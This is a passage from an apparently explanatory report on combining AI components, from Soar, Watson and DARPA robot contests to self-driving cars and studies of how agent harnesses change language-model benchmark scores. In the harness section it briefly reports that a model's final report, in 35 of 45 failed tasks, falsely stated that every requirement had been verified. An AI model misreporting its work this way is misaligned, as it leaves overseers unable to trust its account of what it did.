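CALO's best-known descendant, Siri, did much less. SRI spun off a company to develop it in 2007, and one of the founders, Adam Cheyer, had been a leading engineer on CALO. The first Siri app, released in 2010, could book a restaurant table or call a taxi by connecting a spoken request to an outside web service. Apple bought the company that year. Siri's developers used speech recognition and restaurant booking services that other companies already offered. They chose a limited set of tasks and built the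 connections for each by hand.

Siri is a success for integration, since existing parts gave millions of people something new. But engineers had to do more work for each additional kind of task, so it did not grow into a general assistant. Weak language understanding and narrow learning together most likely explain the limits of both Siri and CALO. CALO could learn a user's preferences within tasks its designers had prepared, but that did not enable it to take on a new kind of job. This explanation of their limits is less certain than the one for Soar, because the yearly tests never varied the components or the connections between them.

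### Watson

IBM's Watson is the best evidence for integration from this period. In 2011 it beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues often contain puns and indirect hints. *Building Watson* (2010), by David Ferrucci and colleagues, describes how it used more than 100 techniques to analyse clues, find possible answers and weigh the evidence for them.

Watson first searched a large collection of text for candidate answers, often hundreds of them. Dozens of scoring programs then judged each candidate. One might check whether it was the right type of thing, such as a city, and another whether the dates fitted. Watson combined the scores into a single level of confidence. In simplified form, the calculation is

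confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

Each s is a score, and the weights w and the constant b are learned from old clues with known answers. Suppose there are only two scores, for type and for supporting text, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −2. A candidate that scores 1 on both has z = 1 and a confidence of 73%. If it is the wrong type and scores 0 for type, z falls to −1 and the confidence to 27%. Watson pressed the buzzer only when its confidence in the best candidate was high enough.

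The team adapted an older IBM question-answering system to the quiz as a baseline. It answered only 13% of clues correctly, and 47% correctly among the 5% of clues where it was most confident. By the end of 2008, Watson was right about 70% of the time on the 70% of clues it was surest of. By 2010 its accuracy on that share of clues had risen to around 85%, which was good enough to compete with champions.

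Combining many weak judges works when they make different mistakes, just as a checker is most useful when it doesn't miss the same errors as the model. IBM's result shows that the benefit can be very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of connecting components, because the team was also adding and improving them throughout. Watson learned the weights from thousands of past clues instead of having them set by hand, so the integration itself depended on training.

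Computing power mattered mainly for speed. The 2008 version needed about two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. IBM spread the work over more than 2,000 processors to get an answer in a few seconds.

Watson did much worse in medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a project that used Watson to recommend cancer treatments, according to a 2016 audit by the University of Texas System. The center shelved the project without using it to treat patients. In 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by a related product, Watson for Oncology, which its developers had trained partly on invented patients. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

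A quiz clue has one short answer, which somebody has usually written down, and IBM had a large archive of clues with correct answers. In cancer treatment, patient records are incomplete and full of abbreviations, and even specialists disagree about the best treatment, so Watson had no large set of reliable answers from which to learn which evidence to trust. IBM also used the Watson name for products that differed considerably from the quiz system, so the medical failures don't all reflect on the original design. Still, they suggest that the main problem was a lack of learning. Watson's components and weights suited one task, and it had no general understanding of language or medicine to help it adapt to another.

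### The missing general component

Supporters of integration can reply that these projects all lacked a competent general component, which language models now supply. The record fits this reply well. Soar had little common-sense knowledge and could not process unrestricted language, and the same weaknesses limited CALO and Watson. Language models have made great progress on both problems.

Some researchers have added a language model to Soar itself. In *CogRec* (2025), a product recommendation system, Soar sends a description of an impasse to a language model. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so Soar does not have to query the model again. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into Soar rules, which programmers used to write by hand. These systems address the lack of knowledge directly, but they can also make errors permanent.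 Chunking is designed to produce a rule that follows from the reasoning in the subgoal, so if that reasoning started from a bad answer, the rule can be wrong too.

The old projects also seem to have identified many of the right connections between components. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten historical architectures with dozens of recent agent systems and found that the recent systems had recreated many of the old mechanisms for memory, recovery from failure and the use of skills, often without any sign that their developers had borrowed them. Combinations of mechanisms are more often missing. For example, none of the systems they reviewed has Soar's full sequence of identifying the type of impasse, solving it in an isolated subgoal and compiling the solution for later use. Fan and Lan don't claim that adding this sequence would improve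 agents, but they propose experiments to test it.

Language models also make components easier to connect. Siri's engineers had to program a separate link between each kind of request and the service that could fulfil it. A language model can often use an unfamiliar tool after reading a description of it, and two programs that both handle ordinary language can exchange information without a special format. The reply therefore applies to some of the problems with connections as well as those with components.

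However, it makes the integration view defensible only for the present. Anyone who thought in 1983 or 2003 that the necessary parts already existed was wrong, and the part that made the difference came from general training. Laird's ratings show how easy this mistake is to make. Soar had something in most of the important categories, and the gaps became clear only when its agents faced new tasks without help. A language-model agent can also have a memory, a planner and a checker and still lack a necessary part.

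Learning is the most likely gap. A language model can give Rosie a huge vocabulary and many facts that no teacher has to explain, which addresses the largest weakness of the old architectures. But the combined system may still be unable to form its own abstract concepts on the job and build on them for years. Laird found this ability missing and considered that the most important gap. Adding a language model will not close it unless existing methods turn out to be enough for continual learning.

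## What robots and self-driving cars show

Unlike CALO and Watson, which received most of their information as words, a robot starts with raw sensor readings. It has to use them to estimate its surroundings, then choose and carry out a movement, even though the surroundings may change in the meantime. Building a robot therefore shows directly how hard it is to connect perception, planning and control. There is also good evidence from robotics because DARPA ran contests in which many teams attempted the same tasks.

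### Shakey's layers

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey from 1966 to 1972. It was a rack of electronics on wheels with a television camera on top, and it could find its way between rooms and push large blocks around. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, divides the system into five levels:

1. The vehicle and its radio link to a separate computer.
2. Low-level actions, such as rolling forward or tilting the camera.
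3. Intermediate-level actions, such as pushing a block or going through a door.
4. A planner called STRIPS, which arranges intermediate-level actions into a sequence that should achieve the goal.
5. An executive called PLANEX, which carries out the plan, monitors the results and replans if something goes wrong.

Each intermediate-level action was a list of conditions with a response to each. When Shakey had to go through a door, the program went down the list to the first condition that held. If Shakey was directly in front of an open door, it drove through. If it was near an open door but badly lined up, it lined itself up. If it was near a door and had no record of whether the door was open, it took a picture. If the door was closed, the action stopped and reported failure. Otherwise, Shakey drove towards the door. The program then returned to the top of the list, so if Shakey lined up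 badly, it tried again.

The project began as an attempt to integrate existing components, but the team had to invent the missing ones. Its founders decided in 1966 to do no extensive research on vision because they thought existing methods were more than adequate. But *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) recounts that very little was available, and the team had to develop its own methods. The team also invented A*, a method for finding the shortest path, and route planners still use many variants of it.

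Even with these inventions, Shakey needed specially prepared rooms. The team painted the blocks in plain colours, kept the lighting even and put dark strips along the bottom of the walls so that the camera could pick out the edges. Shakey probably travelled less than a kilometre in total.

### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the basic design of Shakey and similar robots was wrong. These robots sensed the world, built a model of it, planned inside the model and only then acted. Brooks (1991) points out in *Intelligence Without Reason* that they were painfully slow even with the most powerful computers available. Perception and model-building took much of the processing time and planning relatively little, so a faster planner would hardly have helped. He argued that a complete model of the world is impossible to obtain and that a robot can act competently without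 one.

Brooks's alternative, the subsumption architecture, stacks simple behaviours that each connect sensors to motors, so none has to wait for a finished map. One behaviour might steer the robot away from obstacles while another drives it toward a doorway, and a higher behaviour can override the output of a lower one.

Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that these robots were soon moving quickly around the laboratory while the older kind were still planning. The most ambitious one, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and fetched them. But there is no record of Herbert completing the whole task flawlessly, and by 1998 no other robot built this way had matched it. One critic traced the problem to how the behaviours were connected. Higher behaviours interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to a lower behaviour could force engineers to redesign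 the whole controller.

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at much the same compromise. A fast controller reacts to the sensors, a slow planner looks ahead, and a sequencer between them selects which reaction to use next. Gat explains the division by what each layer stores, which is almost nothing for the controller, memories of the past for the sequencer, and predictions about the future for the planner. Because no real robot avoids every failure, he also wanted the controller to detect its own failures so that the other layers could respond. Most of the parts came from earlier robots, but arranging them in a new way overcame a limit of both older designs.

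### The desert races

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile desert course in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best one covered about seven miles. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), one vehicle crashed into a fence and another went into reverse after encountering sagebrush. Nineteen months later, 23 vehicles started a 132-mile race and five finished, four of them within the time limit.

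The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford-led team had fitted with lasers, a camera and satellite positioning. The car ran about 30 software modules in parallel (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006, *Stanley*). Information flowed in one direction, from the sensors through maps of the terrain to a path planner and then to the steering, throttle and brakes.

One of the most important improvements to Stanley reduced false obstacles. The car's lasers scanned the ground ahead, and its software marked an obstacle wherever two nearby points differed too much in height. When the car pitched on a bump, an error of less than half a degree in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. The team noticed that the error grew with the time between the two measurements, so it replaced the fixed rule with a statistical test that allowed for more error after a longer gap. It then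 tuned the test on recordings of a person driving, treating the ground under the wheels as safe. The share of drivable ground labelled as an obstacle fell from 12.6% to 0.002%.

The team also improved Stanley by connecting its lasers and camera. The lasers detected obstacles only up to about 22 metres ahead, which limited the car to 25 miles per hour, and the team thought it would need 35. The camera reached much further, but nobody could specify in advance what a safe road looks like, because the colour changes with the surface, the light and the dust on the lens. Stanley therefore used the lasers to find a safe patch of ground nearby, learned that patch's colours from the camera image, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres ahead. It could adapt from pavement to grass in less than a second. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera, Stanley would have finished about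 11 minutes later and might have lost.

The team also had a complete working prototype almost a year before the race, which left time for testing. It measured the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to take over. This was about one mile in December 2004 and 20 miles in July 2005. If failures happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of finishing is

e^(−course length / average distance between failures)

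For the July version of Stanley, this gives a chance of e^(−132/20), or about 1 in 700. An even chance would require about 190 miles between failures. Before the qualifying event, Stanley drove its last 418 test miles without a failure. The team left out a radar system that had worked well in tests because its software driver sometimes stalled a computer.

The statistical test and the self-training camera were new to this kind of driving, though both relied on known mathematics. Thrun and colleagues say that the overall design was common and credit machine learning and extensive testing for much of the success. Four other teams also completed the course, two of them from Carnegie Mellon University, and the first four cars averaged between 17.5 and 19.1 miles per hour. Their performance is better evidence, because such a close result would be surprising if one secret invention had been decisive.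 Most of the progress between the two races therefore seems to have come from better components and patient integration, helped by a good deal of learning inside the modules.

The race was also much easier than ordinary driving. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file listing 2,935 points along the course, the speed limits and the width of the corridor, so the cars did not have to find a route. There was no moving traffic, because officials stopped a slower robot before a faster one passed it. Stanley could not tell tall grass from rocks. DARPA's next contest, in 2007, added traffic on a closed set of streets, and several cars drove in it successfully.

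### The Robotics Challenge

DARPA made the tasks more varied at the 2015 finals of its Robotics Challenge, held on a mock disaster site. Each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut with a power tool, complete a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that three teams scored all eight points in one of their two runs, and that the winner, KAIST from South Korea, took 44 minutes.

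Many other robots fell or got stuck. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own explanations. Human operators helped control every robot over a radio link, and operators on all of the top six teams made major errors. The operators usually pointed out where an object was, and the software then planned the movement. No robot could carry out an instruction such as "turn valve 204" by itself.

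Other failures came from small differences between practice and the contest. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. One robot fell because its estimate of the ground's height was off by four centimetres. Another team had developed its software carefully and tested extensively on a replica of the course, but a bug still contributed to a fall on the stairs. None of the two-legged robots that fell got up again.

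Some of the problems came from the layers themselves. Atkeson and colleagues ask how a high-level planner can produce a better plan after a low-level failure that the planner does not represent. For example, a planner that treats the robot as a single moving weight cannot account for an ankle that has reached its limit. Including every joint in the high-level plan would have solved this, but computers could not recalculate such a plan fast enough.

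A simple checker did help Atkeson's own team, whose robot never fell. The team had added a program that detected when the robot was about to push itself over and then froze it, giving the operator time to correct the mistake. Catching errors helped a lot, as it did in the twenty-step task, but here the retry depended on a person.

### From camera image to steering wheel

A modular driving system turns images into steering through a chain of separate calculations. One module finds vehicles, people and lane markings in the image. Others work out where the car is and predict how everything will move. A planner then chooses a path, and a controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. Stanley's basic formula for that last step was

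steering angle = angle of the path relative to the car + arctan(k × sideways distance from the path / speed)

where k sets how strongly the car corrects. If k is 1 and the car is one metre to the side of a parallel path, it turns its wheels by 5.7 degrees at 10 metres per second and by only 1.4 degrees at 40. Engineers can check such a formula, and they can replay recorded data through any module to find a fault.

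An end-to-end system is a single network trained to do the whole job. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had a small network steering a van by about 1990. In 2016, engineers at Nvidia trained a larger one on less than 100 hours of human driving. The network received an image and produced a steering command, and training adjusted its weights to bring that command closer to the human driver's. Nobody labelled the lane markings, but the network learned to respond to them because they helped it predict the steering.

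One weakness of copying is that good drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings rarely show how to get back into it. If the car drifts slightly, the network receives images unlike those in its training and may steer further off course. Nvidia's engineers added cameras on the left and right of the car and paired their images with the steering needed to return to the centre.

Errors also spread differently in the two designs. In a modular system, each module depends on the output of the one before it. During the 2005 race, Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times for up to about a second. The mapping software then combined readings with the wrong times and drew obstacles that did not exist, and the planner correctly steered around them. Four of these incidents caused large swerves. Modules can also discard useful information. If a detector is 40% sure that a shape is a pedestrian but reports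 only shapes above 50%, the planner receives nothing that would make it slow down.

Training an end-to-end network uses errors in the final steering to adjust even the layers that process the image, so those layers can learn which details matter for driving. Part of the tradeoff is that such a network has fewer errors at the boundaries between components, but its mistakes are harder to find because engineers have no separate pedestrian detector to inspect.

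### What Waymo and Tesla use

Tesla and Waymo, the two best-known American developers of self-driving cars, have both moved towards end-to-end learning, but Waymo keeps more structure. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code for city driving with a network that turns camera video into driving commands. Waymo, which also uses lasers and radar, said in December 2025 that it trains its main networks together, so it can use errors in the final driving to correct earlier layers. These networks still pass on explicit descriptions of objects and roads, and a separate system checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

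Waymo has much more evidence from driverless cars than Tesla does. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver. Its researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. Waymo chose where its cars would operate, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but the difference is large. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started offering some rides without an employee in January 2026. Tesla's published crash rates can't be compared with Waymo's because they come mostly from cars with a supervising driver, who may have prevented other crashes.

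These figures show that a system with learned parts and hand-built checks can drive well in selected cities. They don't establish that Waymo's structure makes it safer, since the companies also differ in their sensors, maps and caution. Waymo's cars still have trouble in unusual situations. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past stopped school buses with their lights flashing.

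### Robots that follow instructions

Robot arms have gone through a similar change. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces the movements directly. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) started from a model trained on images and text from the web. Its developers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves to the left, into 256 steps and trained the model to write the step's number as if it were a word. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. Many newer models produce about a second of smooth movement at a time.

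These models replace the separate modules for recognising objects, planning a grasp and moving the arm. They are weaker at long tasks, so some developers add a reasoning model to direct them. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, the upper model can look up the local recycling rules and send the lower one instructions about which object to put in which bin. The company Figure runs the upper model of its humanoid robot at 7 to 9 decisions per second and the lower one at 200. This design resembles the slow planner and fast controller of 1990, but both layers are now trained.

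In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested how much the upper layer adds. Its model π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates the movements for it. The company gave the robot household tidying tasks and varied what chose the subtasks. The robot did best when π0.5 chose them itself, slightly better than when a human expert did. It did worst with GPT-4, which had far more general knowledge but no training on the robot. The upper model evidently has to learn what the lower one can do.

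The second-best version had trained on examples of subtasks but did not write any while it worked. Much of the upper layer's benefit therefore came from this training and remained when the researchers removed the step of writing subtasks. This is absorption, as in speech recognition and Go, though the explicit step still helped, as it did in Go.

### What robots still cannot do reliably

Integration produced working robots wherever people could limit the variety of situations, as with Shakey's painted blocks and Stanley's mapped corridor. Learned networks have since replaced many of the modules, which let robots handle more varied situations faster than engineers could write rules for each new case. But the systems that people trust to run without a driver or operator still combine learned networks with explicit checks, so there is little evidence that either approach makes the other unnecessary.

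As far as is publicly known, no robot can do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home for weeks without human intervention, about as dependably as a person. Soft or slippery objects are hard to handle because cameras reveal little about force, and robots have much less data on touch than on images. Robots also struggle to recover from mistakes that their training did not cover. At a 95% success rate per task, which looks impressive in a demonstration, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would fail about once a day and sometimes break something.

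LeCun's objection also still applies to driverless cars, which learn to drive far more slowly than a teenager does. Developers needed years of recorded and simulated driving, and engineers still have to correct the software when a new problem appears.

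## How much the harness adds to a language-model agent

Language-model agents are easier to experiment on than robots because researchers can recombine models and harnesses and test each combination on the same tasks. By late 2026 they had published many such comparisons, and the results seem to conflict. Changing the harness moved an agent's score by almost 30 points or its cost by a factor of 100 in some comparisons, but made no measurable difference in others.

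### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs from the spring of 2023, were the first widely known attempts to make a language model work on its own. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a model in a loop with a task queue, lasting memory and web access. In each round, BabyAGI called the model once to carry out the first task on a list, once to add new tasks based on the result, and once to reorder the list. AutoGPT had the model write its thoughts, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as a web search, and then ran the command.

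Both programs could work for longer than a single prompt allowed, but they rarely finished anything difficult. Their designs made them likely to get stuck in loops and lose track of their goals, as Herd noticed with AutoGPT. GPT-4 could at first take in only about 8,000 tokens, roughly a dozen pages, so earlier steps soon dropped out of its context. If the program then retrieved the wrong memories, the model could repeat a search it had already done. The same model wrote the plan and criticized it, so it tended to miss its own mistakes. Nothing outside the model checked whether a task was finished, and BabyAGI kept prompting the model for new tasks.

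By the time coding agents became useful, some models could take in a million tokens, and developers had begun to train models inside harnesses. Programming also suits a loop better than most of the tasks people gave AutoGPT, because error messages and tests reveal mistakes the model would otherwise miss.

The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rather than from better models. But the "step-change" that many users noticed that November came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 alongside a major update to Claude Code, so users' impressions can't show how much each contributed.

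### Early measurements

Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers released in 2024, with first showing by experiment that the design of an agent's interface matters. The Princeton team kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, fixed and had it repair bugs in real software projects. With an ordinary command line, it solved 11% of 300 tasks. It solved 18% when the team gave it commands designed for a language model, including a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejected edits with syntax errors.

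The team also changed one feature at a time. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the success rate to 12.7%. A badly designed component can do more harm than a missing one. A search tool that made the model step through results one by one lowered the success rate to 12%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool.

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues tried to put such improvements on a common scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% in a new harness, and a model trained with ten times the compute scores 50% alone. The harness then has a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

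*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports that Davidson's team found compute-equivalent gains of 10 to 100 for some techniques. One harness, LATS, had a gain of about ten. It explores several sequences of actions, scores them and goes back to the most promising one. This takes many more calls to the model, so a harness with a high gain can be expensive to run. The estimated gain also depends on the baseline, because any harness looks good compared with a model that has no tools.

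### New models in the same harness

The survey by Guo and colleagues collects later results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real Python projects. The agent must edit the code so that hidden tests pass. In a version of SWE-agent with extra tools, the success rate rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. The harness also mattered, since GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. These results come from different sources with different settings, and Guo and colleagues warn against reading them as a controlled experiment.

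Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it, so it lacks the open-ended loop of an agent in the usual sense. GPT-4o evidently did better when engineers decided the order of the steps. Claude Opus 4.5 did not need a fixed sequence. It scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of code that leaves almost every decision to the model, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a far more elaborate harness. By then, the model could do much of the planning that AutoGPT had failed at.

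METR reached a similar result in February 2026 when it compared harnesses by time horizon. It usually runs models in one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. Triframe is more complicated. Before each step, it calls the model once to suggest a strategy, several times to propose actions and several more times to rate the proposals. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex.

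METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons to see whether chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the number of tokens Opus 4.5 could use in Claude Code hardly changed its preliminary time horizon.

The makers designed these products mainly for people who check on the work as it proceeds, while METR's tasks run without anyone watching. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help, although there was no user to respond. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the forum post's claim that these harnesses made a large difference to working programmers.

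In other tests, models did better in their developers' own harnesses. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports notable improvements when OpenAI's models moved from mini-SWE-agent to Codex and Anthropic's moved to Claude Code, where they explored, searched and ran code about 1.5 to 2 times as much. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026).

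### Cost can change more than accuracy

Gundlach and colleagues found that the harness had its largest effects on price. They used a public leaderboard that had run 18 models on eight sets of tasks, typically with both a general-purpose harness and one designed for the tasks. In some cases, switching to the specialised harness made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold per year, so a 100-fold drop equals roughly two years of progress.

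That figure describes the strongest cases. Most of the specialised harnesses raised accuracy, but some did so by using far more tokens. The baseline was a general-purpose harness that makes the model write Python code for every action, even a web search, and a different baseline would have given different savings. The specialised harnesses may also work poorly on tasks they were not designed for.

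Smaller comparisons also show that the harness affects token use much more than accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, but each model's success rate varied by no more than eight points. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, with almost the same accuracy.

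More work on a harness does not guarantee improvement either. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's harness for that family of models. They tested each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate averaged 30.5%, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases did best, with 39%.

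Meanwhile, average token use per task grew from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The newer releases had longer standing instructions and took more turns, and the harness resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stopped each run after ten minutes, which may have put the slower releases at a disadvantage. Still, the results are good evidence that months of intense development can increase a harness's token use without making the agent noticeably more capable.

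For a company that pays for millions of runs, a tenfold saving may matter more than a few points of accuracy. A cheaper agent can also make more attempts, which can make new things possible. But solving the same tasks for less money is different from gaining a new ability, and forecasts of dangerous autonomy depend on both.

### Repairing a harness and improving one

How much a new harness helps also depends on how good the old one was. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), AI models tried to improve harnesses of varying quality. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks that involve web research and reading files, the average gain was 0.31 on a normalised scale when the models started from a stub that solved nothing, but only 0.023 when they started from a working harness that already scored 0.596. Results on command-line tasks followed the same pattern.

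This explains some of the most impressive figures in the survey by Guo and colleagues. On WebArena, which tests agents on copies of realistic websites, GPT-4o scored 13.1% with almost no harness and 54.6% with the best one. A model that cannot properly see or operate a web page will fail however capable it is. Once a harness provides the necessary functions, further additions may help much less. METR compared harnesses that all worked reasonably well, so it had less reason to expect a large effect.

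### Claude and GPT trade places

Harnesses also suit some models better than others. METR's preliminary results suggested that Claude Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when both moved to another harness.

The clearest evidence comes from October 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, combined five models with four harnesses, and added Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. They tested these 22 pairings on three sets of tasks, which gave 66 scores. These are the results for the four shared harnesses on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

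| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 52% | 60% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41% | 43% | 32% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 17% | 11% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

Claude leads GPT by five tasks in OpenHands but trails it by 19 in PI. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so chance may explain Claude's lead in OpenHands. It is a much less plausible explanation for GPT's larger lead in PI.

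A higher cost per task did not mean more tasks solved. In PI, GPT cost $4.66 per task, while Claude cost $20.28 and solved half as many. In DeepSeek Harness, GPT cost $19.94 per task and solved fewer tasks than in PI.

A model does not always perform best in its developer's harness. *AgencyBench* (2026) reports that proprietary models did best in their developers' frameworks. Li and colleagues found that Claude did best in its developer's harness on two of the three sets of tasks, but GPT never did best in Codex. Training can reduce a model's dependence on one harness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes its model's consistent results across harnesses partly to training data with varied tools and formats.

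### How small design choices change the result

Li and colleagues read records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. When something went wrong, the model itself almost always began the repair. Success usually depended on whether the harness reported the failure in a form the model could use.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left. It ran an image editor with a script that left out the command to quit, so the editor never exited. PI sets no default time limit for commands and the model had not set one, so it received no further information and the attempt ended after 40 minutes without an output file. In openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model worked out what was wrong, found that the editor had already saved the image, checked it and finished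 successfully.

PI suits GPT-6 Astra better because the model sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands there. Li and colleagues did not establish which features of PI caused Claude's low score. In OpenHands, Kimi often repeats an edit command without the text it is supposed to insert. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures, and this stopped 48 of Kimi's runs. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

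Simple reminders were less useful. openJiuwen's reminder to Kimi to check every requirement before finishing did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs the researchers read. In 35 of the 45 failed Kimi tasks they examined in openJiuwen, the model's final report stated that it had verified every requirement. A second check adds little when it relies on the same mistaken test, as in the discount-code example.

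Harnesses also influence how a model approaches a task. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 used vision to read images in 62% of cases in one harness but only 3% in Claude Code. In *ReCreate* (2026), one model tried the same issues in five harnesses. It solved 147 in the best harness, 184 in at least one, and only 52 in all five. *ReCreate* concludes that better harnesses could recover the 37 issues that the model solved only outside the best one. Some of these extra successes may be luck. A model with an even chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in five independent tries 97% of the time, even in the same harness. A fair comparison would therefore also run the best harness five times.

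### Why no percentage is due to the harness

Epoch AI, a research institute, writes that the harness determines performance on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's raw capabilities do. But the results of Li and colleagues show why a score cannot be divided into one share due to the harness and another due to the model.

Suppose a company replaces Claude in OpenHands, which scores 57.1%, with GPT in PI, which scores 60.3%, and wants to know how much of the 3.2-point gain came from the harness. If it changes the harness first, the score falls by 27 points to 30.2%, and the new model then raises it by 30.2 points. If it changes the model first, the score falls by 7.9 points to 49.2%, and the new harness then adds 11.1 points. The change of harness therefore lowers Claude's score by 27 points but raises GPT's by 11.1. The average of these two effects is a loss of 7.9 points, which doesn't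 match the change in either model's score.

Researchers often ask instead how much of the variation between scores each factor explains. For a complete grid, they can write each score as

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect

The model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall average, and the harness effect is the same for a harness. The pairing effect is whatever remains. Squaring each effect and adding up the squares over the whole grid shows how much of the variation belongs to each. Applied to the scores of Li and colleagues, this calculation gives very different answers for different parts of their data:

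| Scores included | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general computer tasks), five models and four harnesses | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, five models and four harnesses | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, only Claude and GPT in OpenHands and PI | 22% | 11% | 66% |

The pairing column includes some chance variation because each pairing has only one counted run per task. With the same models and harnesses, the share due to the harness ranges from 2% to 30%, depending only on the tasks. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model seems to account for almost all the variation when the comparison includes two models that do badly in every harness. Without the three weaker models and two of the harnesses, the pairing accounts for the largest share.

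This helps explain why harnesses account for more of the variation than models do in the data of Gundlach and colleagues, but less in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where the model accounts for 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price and the set of tasks before comparing how much the model or the harness improved the prediction. Better models tend to cost more, so adjusting for price probably removed part of the difference between models. Their harnesses also varied widely, from a general-purpose one to several designed for particular tasks.

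*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared only three models and three working harnesses. It also measured variation between individual successes and failures, and task difficulty alone explained 32% of that variation. A leaderboard averages over many tasks, which removes most of this variation and makes the shares explained by the model and the harness larger. Both results can be correct, but neither is a general estimate of how much harnesses matter.

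### Do stronger models need less of a harness?

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between harnesses has narrowed. GPT-4o's scores in three harnesses spanned 15.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's scores in three harnesses, including Anthropic's own, spanned only 4.1. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but this does not explain all of it. Moving from the worst harness to the best roughly doubled GPT-4o's ratio of successes to failures but raised Opus 4.5's by only 28%.

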